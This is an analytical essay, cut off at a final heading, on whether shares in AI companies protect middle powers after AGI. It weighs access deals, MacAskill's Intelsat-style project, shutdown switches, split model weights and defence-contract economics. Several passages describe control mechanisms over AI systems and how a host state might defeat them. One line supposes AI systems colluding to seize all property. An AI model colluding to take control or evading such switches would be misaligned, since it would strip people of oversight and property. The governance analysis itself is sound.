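Several writers think ownership will matter more after AI replaces human labour. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) disagrees with people who say money won't matter. He uses "capital" to mean both physical assets, such as factories and data centres, and the money that pays for them.

His main point is that money buys talent badly today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and gave it far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. The best people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care about things other than pay. But a company can copy an AI that does research, so anyone who can afford the computing power can have the best researcher. Money would then buy results much more easily. People without money would lose their main source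 of bargaining power, which is their work, and states would have less reason to look after them.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. Labour and capital have so far complemented each other. In the essay's example, hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, and hands gain value when there are plenty of hammers. Full automation would end this, because machines could then operate without workers.

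In a hypothetical economy that earns $100, workers receive $60 and owners of capital receive $40. Machines then become able to do everything that workers do, and the number of machines doubles five times while workers' earnings and the income from each machine stay the same. Owners now collect 40 × 2⁵ = $1,280 and workers still collect $60, which is 60/1,340 = 4.5% of the total. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls this inference too quick, because some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that people want a human to provide them. Labour's share could stay well above 4.5% if people spend enough of their new wealth on such goods.

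For a middle power, the most important claim may be Trammell's, in Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, that poorer countries might stop catching up with richer ones. Countries have often caught up by attracting investors with cheap and capable workers. If machines do the work, cheap workers no longer attract investors, and a country without much capital of its own has no obvious way to get it. This is a good reason for such a country to buy shares now.

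The control sceptics could accept nearly all of this. Rudolf also expects power to flow from AI instead of from people, and he worries that whoever is on top when that happens will stay there. The sceptics disagree with him about what money can buy. Rudolf's star researcher is available to anyone who can pay for the chips, which assumes that somebody will sell the best models. If the United States kept those models at home, a Korean fund could not get the researcher however much money it had. It might do better with capital it physically holds, such as a data centre in Korea, which can run whatever models Korea has.

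The force sceptics dispute a premise of the essays, that human owners would keep their property at all. Patel, introducing the essay, imagines the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Ben Thompson's reply in Stratechery, *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it contradictory to assume both that AI does everything and that property law stays stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that AI systems will find it very hard to do business if they cannot own property. If they can, he argues, they will end up with all the capital even while human property rights hold, and at some point they may join together to take the rest.

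According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel consider a global progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. But governments strong enough to impose that tax on trillionaires would probably also be strong enough to decide whom the AI obeys. Alexander, who thinks it fairly likely that governments will step in, expects that voters would tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats heavily. That might be good for American voters, but a foreign pension fund that held shares would pay the tax without having a vote.

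He also doubts that AI companies' shares are the obvious choice even if property rights hold. IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution as one might have expected, and neither did Yahoo from the internet. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell intellectual work, which a superintelligence could replace, so at some point an investor would want physical assets. He thinks a fund that tracks the whole market is safer.

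### What Leicht advises middle powers to hold

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted in a May 2026 post called *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. A month later he told Reed in a podcast interview that most countries without their own frontier models would by default get all the risks of AI and few of the benefits. American companies can use their best models to build the next ones, so he expects their lead to grow. Europeans might still be better off than today, with cheaper and better goods, but at some point they could not refuse if the United States wanted land or a military base.

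Leicht recommends that middle powers own things the AI economy cannot do without. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that chip factories need, and South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. An AI might design a cancer drug, but somebody still has to run the trials and build the plant that makes it. Leicht thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this work, and that it becomes more valuable as AI improves. He wants governments to screen foreign purchases of such companies much more strictly, because a country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now may be giving up its place in the AI economy for decades. He also wants factories to install more sensors and switch products faster so that they work well with AI, because otherwise the United States might build its own.

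Middle powers could also build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in their countries. Leicht would have them sign these contracts with the companies instead of with Washington, because a dispute over something else could end a deal with the government. If the government later tried to cut off foreign customers, companies with investments abroad would lobby for exceptions. Bostrom hopes that widely held shares will have much the same effect, but under Leicht's plan the middle powers would also have the data centres on their own soil.

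If all this failed, the only certain protection would be a frontier model of their own. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, and guesses that the project would need 3 million advanced chips. The EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan could afford it together, but they would have to treat it as defence spending and not expect to earn the money back. The same $500 billion would buy about 3% of six leading American technology companies, at Hill and Menke's valuation. The shares would probably earn more, and the owners could sell them on any trading day, but owning them wouldn't give these countries a model that Washington couldn't switch off.

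He thinks the project probably won't happen, because no treasury would want to borrow for it and the United States would object. Washington could withhold chips or the coding tools that AI researchers rely on, or retaliate in unrelated areas such as trade and intelligence. He also doubts that Washington would tolerate a cheaper plan to undercut each American model with a free one about four months after its release, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript of the interview.

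Leicht says less about buying shares abroad than about governments taking stakes to pay for job losses, an idea he dislikes. He thinks the stakes would be too small to pay for much and would give governments a reason not to regulate the companies. He prefers corporate income tax. In *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview with ChinaTalk, he also explains why he thinks "golden shares" would backfire. These are special shares, often government-owned, that carry a veto over specified decisions regardless of their financial value.

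He acknowledges an obvious weakness in his own proposals. The United States would still have more leverage than its allies and a strong incentive to rebuild their industries on its own soil. A bottleneck may last only until the other side finds a way around it, and AI could shorten that time. Still, one reason to hold both shares and factories is that they fail in different circumstances. Shares pay when American companies sell a great deal and the host state lets foreigners collect. A memory factory is most useful when the host state is uncooperative, since the factory's owner can threaten to stop deliveries.

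### What each argument has to assume

The control argument requires that insiders or the host state keep better systems than anyone can buy, for long enough to matter, and that outside shareholders lack the votes to stop them. Nobody has to break the law or seize anything. The force argument requires a much larger change, in which some person, state or AI system becomes strong enough to take property safely, gains more by taking it than by respecting it, and has no training or rules that prevent this. Factories and treaties would then be in danger as well as shares, so the force argument gives a finance minister little help in choosing among the three. Those who expect capital to matter more must assume that human property rights last and that the best systems are for sale. If only the first assumption is true, shareholders will be rich but will still depend on whoever controls the systems.

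## The case that shares matter only when tied to access and control

A middle power that expects the United States to keep the best systems at home could try to negotiate an exception for itself. It could offer to buy a large stake in an AI company in return for things ordinary shareholders do not get, such as guaranteed access to the models, data centres on its own territory, or the ability to switch off the company's computers. People who favour this approach care least about the dividend, because a government that can only collect money has no way to respond if the company or its host state stops selling it what it needs.

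### Shares in return for access

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes tying investment to access. Once the leading developers have listed their shares, middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in them in return for guaranteed access. He wants their companies to be able to buy frontier models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces to get comparable access. Otherwise he expects the United States to leave them far behind, and he can imagine it producing 99% of the world's output.

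A guarantee of access repairs the last step between the total gain and the holder, where the holder tries to turn its money into what it wanted. The earlier steps, R = G × s × h × c, stay as they were, but the guarantee can be worth more than all of them together. Suppose a government with an economy of $3 trillion a year invests $100 billion. At a return of 8%, the stake earns $8 billion a year. Suppose also that losing access to frontier models would cost the economy 2% of its output, or $60 billion a year, and that the guarantee lowers the chance of this from 30% to 10%. On average the guarantee is then worth

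0.20 × $60 billion = $12 billion a year.

If it lowers the chance only from 30% to 28%, because Washington can order the company to cut off foreigners whatever the contract says, it is worth $1.2 billion.

To get such a contract, the government has to buy new shares from the company and negotiate access at the same time, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2019. Buying existing shares on the stock exchange brings the company no money. The government also has to act while the company still needs outside money, because a developer that can pay for its data centres out of profits has much less reason to make concessions in return for a large investment.

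Davidson thinks the companies would be fairly easy to persuade, since a bigger market brings them more customers and higher prices. The American government would be harder, and most of his plan is about gaining leverage over it.

### The rest of Davidson's plan

Like Leicht, Davidson wants middle powers to host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. He thinks this would also give the companies more leverage against their own government, which he says threatened to destroy Anthropic after the company refused to let its systems be used for mass surveillance. Hosting a data centre helps a country with the last step and also raises c, the fraction of its due that a holder collects. As Bostrom points out, the host government could seize the building as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

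Not every middle power could make an attractive offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data centre one year sooner. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive countries, largely because big projects move fastest there, and ranks Germany, where they take longest, last. But a one-year delay in the United States would put it behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. So Canada and Finland already have something to offer, while Germany would first have to build faster. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, where Davidson's plan also appeared, doubted that most middle powers could manage a massive build-out.

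The strongest leverage Davidson describes comes from the supply chain, because the United States needs its allies' chips and chipmaking equipment to stay ahead of China. If the United States refused these countries access and China offered it, they could threaten to sell to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, but he thinks the threat has to be believable to be useful. The threat would help with both c and the last step, because the United States would lose something by breaking an agreement.

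He also wants middle powers to support American foreign policy, to build factories, robots and batteries, and to use AI so heavily that cutting them off would hurt the companies' revenue. He says states with nuclear weapons should make sure they could still retaliate after an attack. He thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up, so he advises against building their own frontier models, which Leicht considers the only certain protection. He hopes access might be enough, since much of the money from AI may go to the owners of factories and brands rather than to AI companies.

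If all this failed, middle powers would demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to help crush them. At a minimum, they would ask that the system never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would protect against the harm a foreign state's power can do, which dividends would not cover, but it would not add to a shareholder's income.

Davidson gives an optimistic and a pessimistic account of this demand. On the optimistic account, the United States would give up very little, because it could still become as rich as it liked, and seizing other countries is not an important goal for it. In return, its allies would cooperate and not threaten its data centres. On the pessimistic account, a binding promise requires the United States to be permanently unable to break it, whether by retraining the AI, building a stronger one, passing new laws or sending in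 the army. Americans might well regard that as insane. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and everybody trying to override it.

He later suggests a promise with a time limit. For example, the AI would refuse to help crush a middle power for the next two years. He thinks that might cover a period in which AI improves mainly through better software on existing chips. After that, progress would need more hardware, and an embargo by the countries that supply it would hurt more. This promise would be easier to accept, but somebody would still have to check that the United States could not undo it during those two years.

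### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher Will MacAskill would build these protections into the ownership itself. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. He tentatively thinks such a project is desirable and feasible, but he expects many details to be wrong and does not plan to pursue the idea further for now. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

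The United States would found the project with eight other countries. The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with it, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Other governments, including China's, could buy in later, as could companies and individuals. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He divides the equity as follows.

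| Holder | Equity | Votes | How it gets the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes | Invest in proportion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear | Reserved for them, half in equal parts and half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only | Buy in stages |

A country is in good standing if it does not train very large models without permission and does not attack members. It receives equity, can buy access to some of the models, and is promised that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country outside this group loses all trade related to AI. The reserved 10% of the equity gives a share of the profit, h, to countries that could never afford to buy one. Half of it is divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive 0.028% of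 the equity from the first half, and a country with 1% of the group's population would receive another 0.05% from the second. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, that country would get about $780 million a year.

The other 90% of the equity has to be paid for. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the holders of that 90% shared the cost in proportion to their equity, the eight other founding members would together pay 15/90 of it, about $167 billion. That is much less than the $500 billion Leicht estimates for an independent project.

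Bostrom thinks other countries would be more likely to get favourable tax treatment as members of an Intelsat-style project than as shareholders in an American company, which would raise c. But their equity in the project would exist only because of a treaty, and he trusts American courts to protect property better than treaty rights.

Existing shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI might do badly out of MacAskill's project. It would hire one or more such companies to develop its AI but would own the resulting models itself. Unless the project's members voted to hand over the intellectual property, shareholders would have a claim on the contractor's fees but not on the profits from AGI. A government that followed Davidson's advice and bought heavily into the companies could see the project take over most of what it had paid for.

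### Split weights and shared switches

MacAskill thinks the United States might break the treaty once AGI exists, for instance by taking full control of the data centres, so he adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with shutdown switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founding member a part. Unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine.

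The method he suggests, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a number in a line or curve. Suppose the secret is 7. Choose any sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each country one point on it. Canada gets the height at x = 1, which is 10, and Japan gets the height at x = 2, which is 13. Together they can work out the line and find where it crosses the axis, at 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Canada alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through its one point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

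Any four founding members could then keep the weights locked, and the United States could not unlock them alone. But a data centre has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half the data centres would be in the United States. Unless the chips could hide the weights from whoever controls the building, the United States could copy them during ordinary use. Splitting the weights therefore works best for a model that the members have not yet agreed to release. MacAskill proposes splitting them only if it is technically feasible. His co-author on an earlier paper about the idea, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, points out in a reply to readers that Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, whereas an AGI project could share only some of it.

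Bostrom suggests a different kind of switch to protect foreign investors in a private company. Each of M countries holds a secret key and uses it to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only while messages from at least N countries keep arriving, so shutting them down takes M − N + 1 countries staying silent. With nine countries and N = 4, six would have to withhold their messages, so no single government could shut the company down.

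An ordinary off switch works only if the command gets through, so the United States could defeat it by cutting the connection. Under Bostrom's scheme, cutting the connection would stop the data centre. The United States couldn't fake the messages that keep it running either, since the data centre can check a signature without being able to produce one. The United States could still send engineers to replace the part that checks signatures, so somebody would have to make that part very hard to remove.

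All these devices mainly raise c by deterring the host state from cutting off payments to foreign holders. If a treaty also promises access, they protect that access too. They do not raise s, the share of the gain that becomes profit.

Owning shares can also make a country less willing to use its switches. A country that owns $100 billion of the company destroys part of its own savings when it shuts the data centres down, and loses its own access to the models. The United States would lose far more, but it would know that a small ally was reluctant to act. An alternative that MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden may avoid some of this. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share of them at any time, without attacking anyone else's property. MacAskill thinks the United States might find this easier to accept than switches on its own data centres.

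### Why a leader would agree

A country that expects to lead anyway has little obvious reason to sell a veto. MacAskill answers that the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers, and recruit American ones who might refuse to work on a purely national project. It would also secure its chip supply and largely control a project with a monopoly on developing AGI.

Sharing costs looks like the weakest of these. The $167 billion from the other founding members would be a saving, but Anthropic raised about $120 billion from its listing and the share sale alongside it, without giving any government a veto. The chips matter more, because money cannot replace them quickly.

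MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or ban their citizens from working on it. They could also threaten to build a rival together, as France, Germany, Spain and the UK did with Airbus, partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He suggests that the democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that they can bargain together.

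He accepts that many of these threats look unlikely now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they could lose everything. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That reply weakens his argument, since the less the United States gives up, the less the others gain.

It also makes the deal depend on what American leaders believe. If they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, they would care more about saving money and have little reason to accept a veto. If they expect AI to improve itself explosively, they would accept larger costs, and other countries would threaten more. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely in the second case, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first view. In the second case, they would presumably also value keeping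 control for themselves more, so bargaining might not become easier.

The coalition might not hold either. One of Forethought's readers asked whether the middle powers would make separate deals with the United States. For example, Washington could offer South Korea excellent access in return for a steady supply of memory chips, and then face a weaker group. This is a serious problem for both plans, because the Netherlands and South Korea have far more to withhold than Canada or New Zealand.

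### If the leader can rebuild

A shutdown switch deters the United States only as long as the country would lose more by losing the data centres than it could gain by breaking the agreement. The loss is roughly the data centres' daily value multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace them. If they are worth $2 billion a day and take 500 days to replace, the loss is $1 trillion. If AI and robots cut the time to 50 days, the loss falls to $100 billion, unless the data centres have by then become ten times as valuable. Better AI would probably raise the daily value and shorten the rebuilding time, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

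The United States could also build spare data centres in advance, without switches, and move a copy of the model there, which would cut its rebuilding time to almost zero. To prevent this, the other members would have to know where large numbers of chips were. Chipmaking countries could at least keep track of what they sold. MacAskill's treaty would also ban members from training models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval and oversight.

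Even a successful shutdown might only delay the United States. If the members abroad switched off their half of the computing power and the United States doubled its remaining half every year, it would be back where it started in a year. Switching off the American half as well would delay it for longer. Davidson supports switches because he worries that the United States might otherwise change its mind once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies' chips. Switches would probably be most useful while AI was improving mainly through software, because the leader would then depend on existing data centres.

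### What 52% leaves to the others

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill does not list paying out profits as a major decision, so the United States would presumably decide how much the other shareholders received. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. They include choosing the developer, releasing a model, and limiting what the AI is trained to value, for instance so that it is not loyal to any one country. These rules would give the other owners some influence over the part of the gain that never becomes profit.

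The two-thirds vote is a weaker protection than it looks. With 52%, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founding members have only 15% between them, so they could not block a decision by themselves if enough later buyers sided with Washington. Companies' shares also carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and votes were counted only among the shares that carry them, the United States would have at least

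52 / 77 = 67.5%

of the votes, which is more than two-thirds.

The real check is therefore the requirement that six of the nine founding members agree, since any four could block a decision. But the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits this requirement, and major decisions there need only two-thirds of the votes. If a final treaty followed that draft, the other founding members could contribute $167 billion and still be unable to stop the United States from releasing a model or changing the treaty.

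No voting rule would let them punish the United States for breaking the agreement, because enforcement is a major decision and 52% of the vote is enough to block it. The plan therefore needs switches and split weights as well as votes.

Even if all of this gave the other members only a delay, MacAskill would still think it valuable. He wants the project to be able to slow down while AI is improving very fast, and says that pausing for even a few months at a time could matter hugely. A middle power that wants lasting influence would have more reason to worry about the treaty's end date. The treaty is interim, and members would have to agree on a permanent replacement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, the United States might be able to make its own chips, which would leave the others with much less to bargain with.

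## Whether a company can turn strategic power into profit

Switches, votes and treaties can help shareholders collect what they are due, but they do not raise s, the share of the total gain from AI that the company turns into profit. A company can earn money from a strategic capability by selling it to its host state, selling it to everyone who will pay, or using it itself. When the host state is the only permitted buyer, it has great influence over the price. Selling to everyone brings in more customers but tends to destroy the advantage, since a weapon that every army owns gives none of them superiority. A company that uses the capability itself needs no customers, but its host state may not tolerate a private power on its territory.

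### Selling to the host state

Suppose a company can spend $10 billion to build a cyber system worth $100 billion to the American military. Any price between those two figures leaves both sides better off, and the price they agree on depends on what each could do without the other. If the law forbids foreign sales, the military is the only buyer (a monopsony), and the company might accept a little over $10 billion. If the company could sell the system to allies for $40 billion instead, it would hold out for at least that much. Export restrictions therefore cost shareholders the foreign sales and also weaken the company's bargaining position at home.

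The company's profit also depends on what else the government could buy. Suppose its system is worth $100 billion to the government and costs $10 billion to supply. If a rival offers a system worth $95 billion for $10 billion, the government would gain $85 billion by buying it, so it will pay the first company at most $15 billion. The first company's profit is then at most $5 billion, the difference in value between the two systems.

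A sole supplier could charge the Pentagon more, but the Pentagon seems to want to avoid depending on one. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and labelled it a supply chain risk. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and the company sued. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, and its chief technology officer said it wanted to diversify its suppliers because of the dispute.

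Without competition, American procurement rules usually tie the price to cost. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which the law caps at 15% of the estimated cost for research and development and 10% for most other work. On the $10 billion system, the fee could be at most $1.5 billion, or 1.5% of what the system is worth to the military. A company can avoid the cap by selling the government a commercial product at its ordinary price, as an AI developer might with a subscription. But then the price reflects what the product is worth to ordinary customers, and the military still keeps the extra value.

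### How the Manhattan Project paid DuPont

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plants that made plutonium for the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told its executives in 1942 that the outcome of the war might depend on their accepting the job. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the executives thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor and worried about losing scarce technical staff. DuPont took the work for its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. The government received all the patent rights and protected the company against losses.

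DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, which the government took years to pay. Time's *How to Make a Buck* puts the plant's cost at $350 million. A 5% fee would have been $17.5 million, or about $143 for each of the 122,000 stockholders DuPont had in 1950. DuPont left Hanford soon after the war, and in 1950 it agreed to build another nuclear weapons plant, also for one dollar.

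DuPont chose these terms itself; the government did not force them on the company. People had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to be accused of profiteering again. Other contractors on the project did take fees. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, received $22,500 a month plus $7,500 for each of its first seven production lines, or $900,000 a year. But that fee depended on how much plant the company operated, not on what an atomic bomb was worth to the United States.

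The patent terms may have mattered more to shareholders than the fee. If DuPont had owned the rights to its reactor designs, it could have tried to sell them to power companies later. An AI developer that built a model for the military under similar terms would lose the civilian business as well as the strategic gain.

### What defence contractors earn now

Modern contractors do much better than DuPont did, though their profits are modest compared with their sales. Lockheed Martin, the largest of them, reported net earnings of $5.0 billion on sales of $75.0 billion in 2025, or 6.7%. Its business segments had an operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) of 9.0%. Edwards (2022), in *GovCon Expert McAleese Offers Analysis of Defense Primes Q2 Financial Results*, reports a margin of about 11% across the large contractors in the second quarter of 2022.

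Low margins do not necessarily mean low returns for shareholders. Federal News Network, reporting on a study for the Pentagon, says that defence companies have lower margins than similar commercial firms but earn more on their assets. The government pays its largest vendors as the work proceeds, customarily up to 80% of the contract's value before delivery, so these vendors need less capital of their own. For example, a contractor that earns $90 million on sales of $1 billion with assets of $400 million makes a 22.5% return on assets, while a commercial firm that earns $150 million on the same sales but needs assets of $1 billion makes 15%.

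Defence work can therefore be a good business for investors who pay an ordinary price for it. It would not support the current prices of AI companies. Anthropic's listing value, for example, requires payments of about $120 billion a year. At Lockheed Martin's net margin, that would take

120 / 0.067 = about $1,800 billion

of sales to the government every year, which is more than the entire American defence budget.

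AI companies' known defence contracts are tiny beside that. In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contracts are worth up to $200 million each (TRT World, *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*). The full $200 million equals 4.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, and 0.6% of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026.

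These figures are incomplete. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying under its May 2026 agreements to use AI on its classified networks, and some formal contracts were still to come. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) also finds significant growth in federal AI contracts. Still, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic says that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the nine months to September 2026.

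Contract size is also a poor guide to how much the military gets from the companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes their relationship as intimate, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the company did not need revenue from the Pentagon. It earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, even though the administration had told federal agencies to drop its tools. We can't know how much faster it would have grown otherwise.

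### Selling to everyone

Commercial customers currently pay far more than armies do, so shareholders would want strategic AI to be sold on the open market. Even there, companies usually keep little of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that nearly all the value of innovations went to consumers and that innovators kept about 2.2%. The estimate covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and counts only profits above the normal return on capital. Nordhaus looked at whether higher productivity led mainly to higher profits, which would mean innovators kept the gains, or to lower prices, which would mean competition took them away.

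Nordhaus explained this figure by two others. Innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and that profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. A simplified calculation shows how these combine. If an innovation brings society the same benefit every year, then

share kept = a × r / (r + d),

where a is the share captured at first, d is the rate at which it shrinks, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a later gain is worth than an immediate one. With a = 7%, d = 20% and r = 9%, the innovator keeps 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29 = 2.2%. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the later years, when copying has eaten away the profit, so at 5% the innovator keeps only 1.4%.

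Two per cent of an enormous gain could still be a large profit. At Nordhaus's rate, a profit of $120 billion a year requires innovations worth about $5.5 trillion a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic pointed to a $40 trillion opportunity, its estimate of the value of all knowledge work in 2025. To make that profit, Anthropic would need to create a benefit equal to about 14% of that figure, or slightly less because its shareholders would also earn a normal return on their capital. That is demanding but not absurd for transformative AI.

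Nordhaus's 2% figure is an average over all kinds of innovations, including many that were easy to copy. It is also a poor guide to gains such as deterrence, because he measured value through the output and prices of ordinary business. A state that avoids a war because its enemies fear its AI adds nothing to those statistics. For strategic gains, 2% is therefore probably too high unless the company finds a way to charge for them.

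Davidson expects AI companies to keep a small share of the gains from AI for two reasons. He points out in Forethought's newsletter that AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, experts' know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and the owners of these can demand part of the gain. He also notes that several frontier companies might sell similar products and undercut one another. A hospital that can choose between two equally good diagnostic models will pay roughly what they cost to run, even if either would save it a lot of money.

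Davidson presents this as a hope, because most of these complementary assets are outside the United States. If AI companies keep little of the gain, more goes to the firms that use AI, many of them in middle powers. So a low s isn't necessarily bad for Japan or Germany. Their shares in Anthropic would return less than hoped, but their manufacturers would do well if they could buy the models. This makes AI shares a reasonable hedge for such a country, since they pay best when its own firms have to give most of their gains to an American supplier.

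Anthropic's accounts offer some early support for Davidson. According to Mint, the company spent almost $9 billion, or about 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the total of its disclosed computing contracts at roughly $637 billion. Much of the money customers pay for Claude therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres. In the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit in the six quarters the filing covers, $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion. That is a margin of 8.4%, slightly below Lockheed Martin's. But a company growing this fast may choose to spend money it could have kept as profit, so one quarter is weak evidence of its eventual margins.

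### If one company stays ahead

The case for a high s depends on a monopoly that lasts. Suppose ten customers value a model at $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100, for a total of $550, and running it costs almost nothing. Two sellers with equally good models would compete the price down towards zero and earn almost nothing. A single seller that charged everyone $50 would sell to six customers and earn $300, or 55% of the total. If it could charge each customer what the model was worth to them, it would earn the whole $550. An AI company that could see how its customers used the model might get fairly close to charging each of them that much.

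AI could also depart from Nordhaus's average if its profits faded more slowly than those in his data, which shrank by a fifth each year. If the leading company's best models did most of the work of building the next ones, its rivals might never catch up. A company that captured 30% of the value at first, and whose share then shrank by only 5% a year, would keep 0.30 × 0.09 / 0.14 = 19% of the value, nearly nine times the share Nordhaus found.

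Bostrom's AGI Corp would probably be better able than today's companies to turn strategic power into profit, especially if the United States waived the antitrust rules that might stop it from buying its competitors. If there were several companies instead, Bostrom expects that competition might remove a substantial part of the profits. He considers this fairer because customers everywhere would benefit, but it would hurt anyone relying on the shares.

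I doubt that a monopoly would last long enough at these margins to justify relying on it. The company would charge most of the world's businesses nearly everything AI was worth to them, which would give every government a reason to tax it, regulate its prices or fund a competitor. But the United States might prefer a profitable monopoly if most of the revenue came from abroad, since it would collect tax on the profits and American shareholders would receive much of the rest.

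### Capabilities kept off the open market

A company might not sell its most strategic capabilities, however much it could charge for them. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

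These cases are good evidence that developers may withhold the most strategic capability from ordinary customers, at least at first, but much weaker evidence about profit. Both companies kept selling models for ordinary work, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Selected users may also pay high prices, or the developer may release the capability later. A later release would presumably earn less, though, because rivals might have caught up and defenders would have had time to repair their systems.

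A company could therefore be very profitable overall and still earn almost nothing from strategic power. Suppose that 40% of the total gain comes from ordinary uses, of which the company keeps 10%, and the other 60% is strategic, of which it keeps 0.5%. Then

s = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 4.3%.

About 93% of the profit comes from ordinary uses. The shares capture hardly any of the strategic gains, though an investor who looked only at the 4.3% might think they captured a fair part of every kind of gain. Strong revenue growth at AI companies is therefore not evidence against the sceptics, who mostly accept that ordinary sales will be profitable.

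### Using the power itself

A company that keeps its best system to itself could use it for its own benefit. Much of this would be ordinary business, such as using the system to design drugs and then selling them. The company might also make money from threats. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) showed that a seller can sometimes earn more by not selling at all. Suppose each of two rival states would gain $10 billion from a weapon and lose $50 billion if the other got it. Either state would pay up to $60 billion for the weapon, $10 billion to have it and $50 billion to keep it from its rival. The company could instead tell each state that the other will get the weapon unless it pays $50 billion. Both pay, and the company collects $100 billion and keeps the weapon.

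This is the only way a company might be paid close to the full strategic value. Both states would have to believe that the company was free to carry out its threat, even though one of them may be its host state. For that, the company would need something like a state's own power. A California company that tried this on the US government would probably soon lose its independence.

### The East India Company

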